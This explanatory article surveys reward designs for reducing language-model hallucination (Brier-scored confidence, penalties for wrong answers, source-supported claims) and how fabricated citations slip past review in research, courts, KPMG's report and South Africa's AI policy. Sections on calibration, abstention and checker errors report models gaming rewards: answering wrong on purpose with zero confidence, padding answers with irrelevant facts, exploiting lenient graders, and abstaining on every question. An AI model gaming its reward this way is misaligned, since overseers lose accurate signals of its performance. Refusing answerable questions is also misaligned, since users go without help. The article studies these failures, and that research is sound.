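Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1, and training makes a response more likely if it scores above the average for its question. On one question the model gives two right answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know". The average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less likely. On another question it gives three wrong answers and one "I don't know". The average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more likely. The same rewards teach the model to answer the first question and abstain on the second. If wrong answers and abstentions both earned 0, as in most training for reasoning, an abstention could never score above average, so training would never favour it.

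The reward can come from an answer key, a scoring rule, a search-based checker or, where nobody knows the truth, peer prediction.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train a model to state its confidence q along with each answer. With c equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (q − c)².

The second term is the Brier score.

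| | 90% confident | 50% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | −0.81 | −0.25 |

Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, a model earns the most on average by reporting its confidence honestly. An honest report of probability p earns p² on average, so the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on questions that came with documents, some of which lacked the evidence needed to answer. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers, with answers grouped by confidence.

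| | Accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other tests | Calibration error on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term nearly eliminated the calibration error on the training task with almost no loss of accuracy. But the model still answers every question, so its error rate is about the same as without the term. The term helps only when a reader or a program acts on the stated confidence. The stated confidences also separate right answers from wrong ones less well than the calibration error suggests. A model that always stated 62% confidence would have a Brier score of about 0.24, and the trained model's was 0.21.

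A model should not be rewarded for calibration alone, because it can achieve calibration by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and claiming 0% confidence. When Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with only the Brier or the logarithmic score as the reward, its accuracy fell almost to zero (*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*).

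Adding a point for correctness doesn't always prevent this. If the Brier term counts double, a deliberately wrong answer scores higher than the best answer whenever the best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. With the logarithmic score, the threshold is about 65%. On questions with missing documents, training for correctness alone gave 63% accuracy on easy questions and 21% on hard ones. Doubling the Brier term reduced this to 53% and 10%, and using the logarithmic score reduced it to 20% and 2%. Some of the models' final answers were "Unknown", with a confidence of zero.

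This failure shows up as a drop in accuracy that is largest on hard questions, while calibration may look excellent. Damani and colleagues' version avoids it, as did a logarithmic term with a much smaller weight. Testing on one dataset is not enough, because the same faulty rewards did little harm on one set of mathematics problems but reduced accuracy to nearly zero on another.

### Penalising wrong answers

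In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with the 1, 0 and −1 rewards from the example above, which amount to a confidence target of 50%. When the questions came with retrieved web pages, training cut the model's error rate from 43.5% to 19.4% and raised its accuracy from 48.8% to 56.6%. Without retrieval, errors fell from 44.5% to 16.3%, but accuracy also fell slightly, from 40.1% to 38.7%. Training can evidently improve how a model uses documents, but it does little to help the model recall facts.

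Changing the reward for abstaining moves the threshold, as *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found. When Wei and colleagues raised the reward from 0 to 0.5, which corresponds to a threshold of 75%, the error rate fell by another 3.6 points, but accuracy fell by 6.1 points.

These rewards can also make a model abstain far too often. Early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and abstaining always earns the higher reward in those groups. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "abstention trap". Once the model abstains every time, all the rewards in a group are equal and it stops learning. The warning sign is a rapid rise in abstentions while right answers become rarer.

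KARL changes the reward according to whether the model seems able to answer the question. If at least one answer in the group is right, right answers get 1 and all other responses get −1. If none is right, abstentions get 1 and wrong answers get −1. The first stage of training rewards only correctness on some questions, so that the model practises answering before it learns to abstain. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B, trained on general questions and also tested on biomedical ones.

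| | General: right | Wrong | Biomedical: right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 55.8% | 43.9% |
| Reward for correctness only | 56.3% | 43.7% | 66.0% | 34.0% |
| TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 39.0% | 4.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 57.7% | 9.5% |

KARL gives more right answers than TruthRL but also more wrong ones. TruthRL is the better choice if a wrong answer does more than 1.5 times as much harm as a right answer does good on the general questions, or more than 3.4 times as much on the biomedical ones. Some of the difference may come from a lower threshold for answering instead of better judgement. In a group of eight where the other seven responses all attempt an answer, KARL's rewards favour answering once the chance of being right exceeds about 20%.

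Each of these models has a single threshold built in. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tried to train one model for every threshold by stating the threshold and the penalty in each question, but the model behaved much the same whatever the threshold. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* traces the failure to the standard form of GRPO, which divides each reward's distance from the group's average by the group's standard deviation. In a group with one wrong answer and three abstentions, the wrong answer earns −1 at a threshold of 50% and −9 at 90%, but the division turns both into −1.73, so the size of the penalty has no effect. Only groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions preserve it, and those are rare.

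The new method, RLEC, omits the division. It also gradually shrinks all the rewards at high targets during training, because penalties approaching infinity would make training unstable. On average across eight tests, raising a 4-billion-parameter model's target from 10% to 90% increased abstention from about 19% to 49%. The share of given answers that were right rose from 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

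### Rewarding support from sources

A long answer has no single entry in an answer key, so its reward has to come from a checker that compares claims with documents. Speed is a problem, since training requires many thousands of checks. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cut the time VeriScore needs for one response from two minutes to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel. Their reward is

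F/(T + 1) + λ·ln(1 + F) + μ·W,

where T is the number of claims, F is the number that the search results support, and W is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer to the original model's. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and preference count. The table shows averages over six tests for Llama 3.1 8B. The last column is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

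| Reward | Supported share | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | – |
| Supported share only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Supported share and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Supported share and preference | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |

The version with the most supported claims, and the highest share of supported claims, was also the least helpful. It had learned to add true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, a model asked who Leon Wildes was replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. A developer who looked only at the factual measures would have chosen this version. Adding the judge's preference to the reward prevented the problem and still halved unsupported claims.

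A simpler reward gives 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. Chen, Asai and colleagues used it to train Qwen3 8B in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). The average number of claims in the model's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before and 8.6 after). Its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, went from 54.7 to 53.9. Training on VeriScore instead lowered that score to 42.2, though the VeriScore reward seems to have lacked the preference term that fixed the same problem for Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. Training on a model judge's overall ratings made the biographies less accurate than before.

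Rewarding the share of supported claims encourages a model to pad its answers, while an all-or-nothing reward encourages it to say less. If eight of an answer's ten claims are supported, adding ten obvious truths raises the supported share from 80% to 90%. Under the all-or-nothing reward, each extra claim lowers the chance of passing. If each claim has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims passes 60% of the time and one with twenty passes 36% of the time. "I don't know" always passes, so a model that maximized only this reward would never answer anything.

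The penalty for drifting from the original model prevents this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set it too low, the answers became short and uninformative, with fewer errors but a lower AlpacaEval score. They raised the penalty and stopped training if the score on any of ten general tests dropped by more than 10%. Other designs reward completeness directly. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, compares each answer with a list of facts it should contain.

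### When the checker makes mistakes

A checker's mistakes change how confident the model learns to be before it answers. With the 1, 0 and −1 rewards, the threshold should be 50%. If the checker fails to recognise 30% of right answers, the threshold rises to 71%. If it instead accepts 30% of wrong answers, the threshold falls to 29%, and training encourages guessing.

Wei and colleagues saw an extreme case when they replaced their model-based checker with a simple rule-based one. The trained model had an error rate of only 3.6%, but it abstained on every other question, so its accuracy was zero. This probably happened because simple rules reject correct answers that are worded unexpectedly.

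The harm from a lenient checker is harder to see because the reward keeps rising. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and from the stronger GPT-OSS-120B, using a panel of other judges as a reference. With GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then levelled off. The reward and the panel's scores rose together with the stronger checker, but the panel still rejected 15–21% of the newly credited points in medicine and 19–28% in science.

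The checker's instructions can also let unsupported claims through. The all-or-nothing reward penalises only contradictions, so a claim that no document mentions, such as Marie Curie rehearsing her lecture on the train, does not lower the reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues' evaluation did count unsupported claims as errors, and their share in biographies still fell from 76% to 46%, so the model had not simply switched to inventions that nobody could refute.

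*MARCH* (2026) addresses another weakness, that a checker may be swayed by the answer it is checking. Its checker answers questions about the claims using only the documents, without seeing the original response. The model loses its reward if any of the checker's answers doesn't match its claims.

The general safeguard is to measure progress with a checker not used in training. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues used different models for training and evaluation, but both models ran the VeriScore procedure, so they could miss the same errors. The study also had no human ratings. When three different models graded TruthRL's answers, the error rates were all between 18% and 20%. This agreement is better evidence that the trained model hadn't merely learned what one grader accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proposes using audits to correct the training, which in simplified learning problems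 reduced exploitation of the checker and increased the share of correct answers.

### What laboratories report

A system card describes how a laboratory trained and tested a model. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of the card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview (2026), reducing hallucination was a core training objective. Anthropic tested separately for false statements about the world and false statements about the user's input, and reported that the model did better than any earlier Claude model on nearly every measure of honesty.

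OpenAI's 2025 measurements on real ChatGPT traffic are more informative because they also count correct claims. The earlier reasoning model o3 got 12.7% of its claims wrong. The rate for gpt-5-thinking was about a third of that, while correct claims per response fell only from 7.7 to 7.2. The faster gpt-5-main got 9.6% of its claims wrong, about a quarter less than GPT-4o, but made 5.9 correct claims per response instead of 6.8. Saying less can't be the main reason for gpt-5-thinking's improvement, but it may explain some of gpt-5-main's.

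Neither comparison isolates the effect of a reward, because successive models also differ in data, size and other aspects of training. The best evidence about particular rewards therefore still comes from experiments on small open models.

### Beyond the training subjects

Those experiments suggest that a habit of abstaining carries over quite well to new subjects. KARL's training on general questions cut errors on biomedical ones from 44% to 10% without reducing accuracy. TruthRL, trained on factual questions, made slightly fewer errors on school mathematics (12.7% instead of 16.3%) and gained 1.6 points in accuracy.

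Calibration carries over less well to new tasks. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on its training task and 0.21 on other tests, still about half the original model's error. On unfamiliar questions, its confidence levels for competing answers often added up to more than 100%.

The training doesn't give the model facts it lacks. When Chen, Asai and colleagues made their trained model answer every question in a test of obscure facts, it got 20.6% right, compared with 20.2% before training. When allowed to abstain, it declined 55% of the questions, and the share of its answers that were right rose from 22% to 40%. It had learned something about the limits of its knowledge, but most of the answers it gave were still wrong.

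RLEC's results show the same limit more sharply. Its 30-billion-parameter model was trained on mathematics problems and questions that came with documents, and it met every confidence target on a hard mathematics exam. On SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts, it got 8.3% right when it had to answer every question. When allowed to abstain, it did so far more often than a model trained only for correctness, but its accuracy was still an average of 37 percentage points below the target. That implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, so it had learned to abstain more often without learning which questions it could answer.

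## How checking performs in courts, research and business

Even a well-trained model makes some false statements, and the people who use its answers have to catch them. In ordinary use there is no list of correct answers to check against, so researchers mostly count the errors that users missed. These counts show where checking failed but not how often it worked, because an author who deletes an invented reference before publication leaves no record of it.

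### Invented references in research papers

Scientific references are the easiest errors to count, since a cited article either exists or doesn't. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where researchers post work before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of published biomedical articles. The procedure had four steps:

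1. A program extracted the title of each reference and searched two large databases for similar titles. It found a match for 95.1% of references.
2. A small language model removed entries that didn't look like academic references and corrected badly extracted titles, and the program searched again. This left 1.54% unmatched.
3. A search of Google Scholar cleared any reference with a matching record there, and any title that several papers had cited.
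4. The researchers compared the share still unmatched with the share before language models came into wide use.

Some genuine references never match a database record, usually because they have formatting errors or because no database lists them. The rate of these failures was fairly steady until late 2022. Zhao and colleagues attribute only the rise above that rate to language models, so they can estimate how many references are invented without identifying which ones.

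| | Estimated share invented, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If these trends continued to December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Almost two thirds of the August count comes from PubMed Central, where it must be scaled up from the sample. SSRN's high rate of 1.91% is based on less data, with 767 invented references out of about 40,000.

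Zhao and colleagues call their estimate conservative, mainly because they ignored small differences in spelling and looked only for titles that don't exist. They counted a citation as correct if the article was real, even if it didn't contain the claim it was cited for. They also found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that match no publication but already appear in other papers' reference lists. An invented title that several papers have copied would therefore pass the Google Scholar check, which gets weaker as the copies spread.

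The count could also be too high, because anything else that made references harder to match after 2022, such as new journals missing from the databases, would look like hallucination. But invented references were more common in arXiv subfields where more of the writing showed signs of AI assistance (a correlation of 0.44), and in individual papers that showed more of these signs. Language models fit the rise better than any other explanation, though this evidence doesn't prove that they caused all of it.

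Rates were highest in the social sciences and computer science, and higher for small teams than for large ones. On affected papers, the last author, who in many fields is the senior one, had published 62% less before 2023 than the last author on similar papers on arXiv, 73% less on SSRN and 27% less in PubMed Central. By 2025 that gap had largely closed, so these authors had increased their output faster than the others. Inexperienced authors may not know the literature well enough to notice a fake reference, but the comparison can't separate this explanation from heavier use of AI or carelessness.

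Invented references tend to look respectable. When their author names matched real researchers, those researchers had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than the people credited in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have male names.

Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references. On arXiv, the share of papers with no match for up to a tenth of their references rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with no match for at least half rose by 0.1 points. The average arXiv paper in the study has about 30 references, so if one is invented, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-six chance of finding it.

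Moderators at arXiv stop some papers that contain invented references. By August 2025, invented references were 4.5 times as common in a set of 30,981 rejected manuscripts as in accepted ones. But Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of invented references got past the moderators. Moderators don't audit reference lists, so they probably rejected most of these manuscripts for other faults.

Reviewers and editors rarely correct invented references in the papers they accept. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to the versions later published in journals, and found that 85.3% of the invented references were still there. This figure excludes papers that journals rejected, so it isn't the share of invented references that peer review misses overall. Rates were lower in leading journals and higher in the least cited ones, but a journal's standing made no clear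 difference among those in between.

### Products that show their sources

Some companies sell tools that retrieve documents and cite them, which should make answers easier to check. In a study published in 2025, Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested leading legal research tools of this kind and found that they hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. The study showed that tools with retrieval can still hallucinate, but it is a less useful guide to today's products, which use newer models.

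Errors from such tools still reach courts. In *United States v. Farris* (April 2026), a lawyer admitted using Westlaw's CoCounsel, and the appeal court warned that tools from trusted legal suppliers carry the same risk. One case can't establish how often these errors occur.

In a newer audit, Haus Research checked 1,826 citations that the search chatbot Perplexity gave for claims about 210 technology companies, according to The AI Downside's *Perplexity Cites Its Sources. Two Audits Say the Sources Don’t Check Out* (2026). It found that 34.7% led to pages that wouldn't open or that contained none of the cited figures. Citations for questions about who runs a company did worst, with 44.3% passing.

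The 34.7% combines dead links with pages that don't support the answer, so it is not the share of claims that are false. A correct figure may also have disappeared from a page since Perplexity read it. On the other hand, the test can miss unsupported answers, because a page that contains the right number can pass even if the number refers to something else. Facts about technology companies change quickly, so other subjects may give different results.

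A second audit, by Trellner Research, found that three connected websites had generated 215,128 "best software" pages aimed at AI search engines, and that this network had become the third-largest source of evidence for Perplexity's product recommendations. Testing Perplexity's links would not reveal this problem, because the cited pages exist and may well say what Perplexity reports. Readers also have to ask who wrote the pages and why.

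### Court cases

The best-known failure of checking is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, quotes the judge's remark that "a fake opinion is not 'existing law.'"

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, has kept a public list of court cases involving AI hallucinations since 2025. It had 2,334 entries by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Charlotin's page, *AI Hallucination Cases*, explains that the list includes decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on hallucinated material, plus some in which AI use was only alleged. The list therefore omits fabrications that no judge noticed or wrote about. Its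 coverage also varies by country and is best for the United States. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) reports that a separate British list had reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, downloaded Charlotin's list on 12 October and counted the American entries. Of the 1,492 entries, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The number involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026. The list doesn't identify the tool in about four fifths of the lawyers' cases. ChatGPT is the most common tool in the rest, but 30 to 40 entries name products sold to lawyers. Nobody knows how many lawyers use each product without incident, so these counts can't show which is safest.

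The number of cases worldwide has fallen during 2026. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the fall mainly to better models and tools, and says that there aren't many cases, all things considered. He may be right, especially since lawyers seem to be using AI more. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of law students in summer jobs used it at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But the counts for the latest quarters are probably incomplete. Charlotin's total grew by 150 between 10 October and 23 November, more than the 117 cases he had logged for the fourth quarter, which suggests that some decisions reach his list months late. Courts may also have stopped remarking on these errors because they are no longer surprised by them.

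Even the cause of an error can be uncertain. On 4 December 2026, in *State v. Smith*, the Nebraska Supreme Court found that a brief in a criminal appeal cited two fictitious cases. The lawyer admitted that she hadn't checked properly but said that nobody had used generative AI to write that part of the brief, and the court didn't determine where the cases came from. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) points out that one tracker of AI failures listed generative AI as the system involved, although its entry correctly summarised the lawyer's denial.

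The cause hardly mattered to the court. It removed the citations and the arguments that depended on them, referred the lawyer to its disciplinary counsel, and repeated that lawyers must verify their authorities whether or not they use AI. Other American courts also hold whoever signs a filing responsible for it, but they disagree about whether to require extra paperwork. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, considered requiring a certificate about AI use in every filing and decided against it. The Ninth Circuit required certificates for two years from one firm it had punished. According to UNC Law Library, one state changed its court rules in 2026 to require filings to include verification that the cited authorities exist and the citations are accurate.

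Fines alone give lawyers only a modest reason to check. Vaquill found a sum of money in 158 cases involving American lawyers, and the median was $3,000. If checking a brief takes two hours and costs the firm $600, a firm that cared only about the fine would check only if skipping the check carried more than a 20% chance of paying $3,000. Other consequences are heavier. Charlotin's list records a professional sanction in 116 of the 587 cases, and in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. In that case and another, the judges wrote that the penalty might have been lighter if the lawyers had been frank when the error was discovered.

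Several lawyers made matters worse when they tried to correct their filings. In the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, lawyers deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that the cases had supposedly supported. The judge called this a cover-up, and the total bill reached $110,204. Masnick reported on the technology site Techdirt that lawyers for the National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, replaced a brief that cited fake cases with one that contained more of them. Another lawyer, told that quotations in his filing didn't exist, removed the quotation marks but kept the inaccurate account of the cases.

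That last lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees. The decisions he cited were real, so finding the problem required reading them rather than just looking up their names.

### Two documents that passed review

In October 2025 the accounting and consulting firm KPMG published a report on how companies use AI agents to serve their customers. It withdrew the report in 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London told the *Financial Times* that the report's descriptions of their AI systems were wrong, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*. A spokesperson said that KPMG expects its people to validate AI content and verify independent sources, so the firm had assigned the check to the people who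 prepared the report.

GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI text and false references, checked the report's 45 citations. Its investigators judged in *Chasing the Hallucinations* that five accurately identify a real source, 28 have a wrong title, author or date but probably refer to a real source, and 12 are too vague to trace. They also judged whether the source supported the report for each of the 33 traceable citations. The table combines the two sets of verdicts.

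| | Supports the claim | Partly | Doesn't support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate citation (5) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Faulty citation (28) | 11 | 5 | 12 |

The numbers are small, but claims with accurate citations did not appear to be better supported. One footnote cited a 2019 press release from a Japanese railway as evidence that the railway used AI agents, but the press release doesn't mention AI. Another passage credited an Austrian electricity company with technology that belonged to a Swedish start-up it had invested in.

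GPTZero profits from findings like these, and it defines hallucination broadly enough to include a paraphrased title. It infers that an AI tool wrote the references from the pattern of mistakes, such as topics listed as authors. The complaints from the four organisations are stronger evidence, because the organisations knew what systems they were running.

Civil servants drafted South Africa's national policy on AI, their department consulted specialists, and the minister, Solly Malatsi, reviewed it. The Cabinet then approved the draft for public comment in two sittings, on 25 March and 1 April 2026, according to SAnews' *Minister announces withdrawal of draft AI Policy* (2026). Nobody in that process had verified the references, The Next Web noted. Journalists at News24 found that at least six of the 67 academic references were invented, and Malatsi withdrew the policy on 26 April.

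Malatsi said that his side had been "very, very robust" in its comments on the document from the first draft on, according to Schutters (2026) in *Hallucination-free (hopefully)*. But the comments evidently concerned the policy itself and not its references, and Malatsi's explanation became the headline of Whitehead (2026), *'We Didn't Interrogate the Bibliography'*. Moonstone's *AI policy rewrite begins as department traces source of fake references* reports that by late May the department had suspended two officials and planned an outside panel of experts and new internal controls on AI. The six or more false references have delayed the policy by nearly a year, with the new draft due in March 2027.

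Days after the withdrawal, South Africa's Department of Home Affairs found invented references in a white paper on immigration that the Cabinet had also approved. The department hired a law firm to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT was released.

### Why people miss the errors

Checking every citation may take more time than the model saved. If it takes eight minutes to find a source and compare it with the text, 45 citations take six hours. But the time needed doesn't explain either failure, because a much smaller check would probably have caught the problem. At least six of the 67 South African references were invented, so looking up ten at random had a 64% chance of finding one, and looking up twenty had an 89% chance. Only five of the 45 citations in the KPMG report were accurate, so looking up any two had a 99% chance of finding a fault.

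A spot check works well when errors are common and one is enough to send the whole document back, but it works badly on the typical contaminated research paper, which has one invented reference among 29 genuine ones. Reviewers who find that the first few references are sound will conclude that the author was careful. That inference is fair for a human author, since someone who invents references usually has worse habits too, but a model can produce a correct reference and an invented one in the same list and format both perfectly.

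Footnotes also change what readers feel they need to check. Readers take a footnote as a sign that the writer consulted the source, but a model may have added it to fit a finished sentence. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and found that no model gave a formal citation in any of 3,030 responses unless asked. All the invented citations came in response to such requests. An organisation that asks a model to add references to a finished draft to make it more reliable may therefore add errors while making the draft look better researched.

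In an experiment by Danry and colleagues, which Zhao and colleagues cite, deceptive explanations written by language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. How convincing a text sounds is therefore a poor test of whether it is true.

When several people review a document, each may assume that another has checked the sources. The South African officials, specialists and ministers all had reasons to read the policy, but none had the task of opening the references. Another general reviewer would have done little to help. Assigning one person to go through a list of the references and record what each source says would have made it visible if any had been skipped.

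General warnings seem to be a weak substitute. KPMG had guidelines, and the lawyer who removed the quotation marks helped to run his firm's AI policy. But these cases can't show how many errors such guidelines prevented elsewhere. A fair test would randomly assign readers to see the same answers with no aid, a general warning, the model's stated confidence, or a link to the exact passage. Some answers would contain planted errors. Researchers would record how many errors each group caught, how many true statements it rejected and how long it took. Counting clicks on links would not be enough, because a reader can open a page without comparing it with the claim.

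There is better support for showing people the evidence. In Huang and colleagues' tests, specialists judged claims far more accurately after reviewing what automated checkers had collected. Unlike a busy reader with a list of links, these specialists had the evidence in front of them, and it was their job to rule on each claim.

### Screening and false alarms

Institutions can spare readers the first step of checking by running software over every document. arXiv's moderators already use automated tools, though not to audit references. Conferences rely heavily on peer reviewers, who miss a good deal. *NeurIPS, one of the world’s top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers* (Goldman, 2026) describes how GPTZero reported more than 100 invented citations in papers that had passed review at NeurIPS. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of references checked.

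In the citation audit, 1.54% of references had no match after the second step, before the search of Google Scholar. If a journal flagged references at that rate, 37% of papers with 30 references would receive at least one flag, assuming that the failures are spread evenly. At arXiv's estimated rate of 0.39% invented references, roughly three quarters or more of the flags would be on genuine references. Searching Google Scholar removes many of these false alarms, but it also clears some invented references as their titles accumulate there.

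Software that judges a reference by its appearance does worse. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* reports a classifier that uses only the text of the reference. It works partly because invented references tend to list fewer authors. On citations from a model it hadn't been trained on, it scored 0.834 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier with that score might catch three quarters of the invented references while flagging a quarter of the genuine ones. Among 1,000 references, four of them invented, it would catch three and wrongly flag 249. It could help to decide which references to look up first, but if a journal used it to reject papers, most of the authors rejected would be honest.

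In the same audit, agreement between models was a much better filter. The share of citations that were real rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when at least three models gave the same one. Models rarely invent the same article independently, so agreement helps more here than it does with common misconceptions. The filter is useful for choosing sources from a model's suggestions, but it would be a poor test of a finished paper because three models might not all suggest a real article that few people cite.

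Stricter definitions of hallucination also produce more flags. GPTZero's software treats a paraphrased title or a wrong author as a possible hallucination, so it marked most of KPMG's 45 citations in red. GPTZero's investigators could still connect 33 of the 45 to a likely source. The flags were useful here because many of those sources didn't support the report. In a journal that cites old or translated works, the same setting could flag many harmless errors.

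Courts have an easier task in one respect, because they keep the records that lawyers cite. Free Law Project, a non-profit organisation, offers free tools that compare citations with real court records. Hicks notes that the mistakes to look for range from fake cases to arguments that subtly harm the client. Looking up a case name shows only whether the case exists, so it would not have caught the removed quotation marks or the Oregon lawyers' unsupported statements of law.

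When a reference is flagged, journals and courts can ask the author for a copy of the source or a link to it. An honest author who has read the article can usually supply one in minutes, so a false alarm wastes little time. An author who can't supply one has cited something unread or nonexistent. An editor could also ask for the passage that supports the claim, which would catch some real articles cited for claims they don't contain. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few references on which the paper's argument depends.
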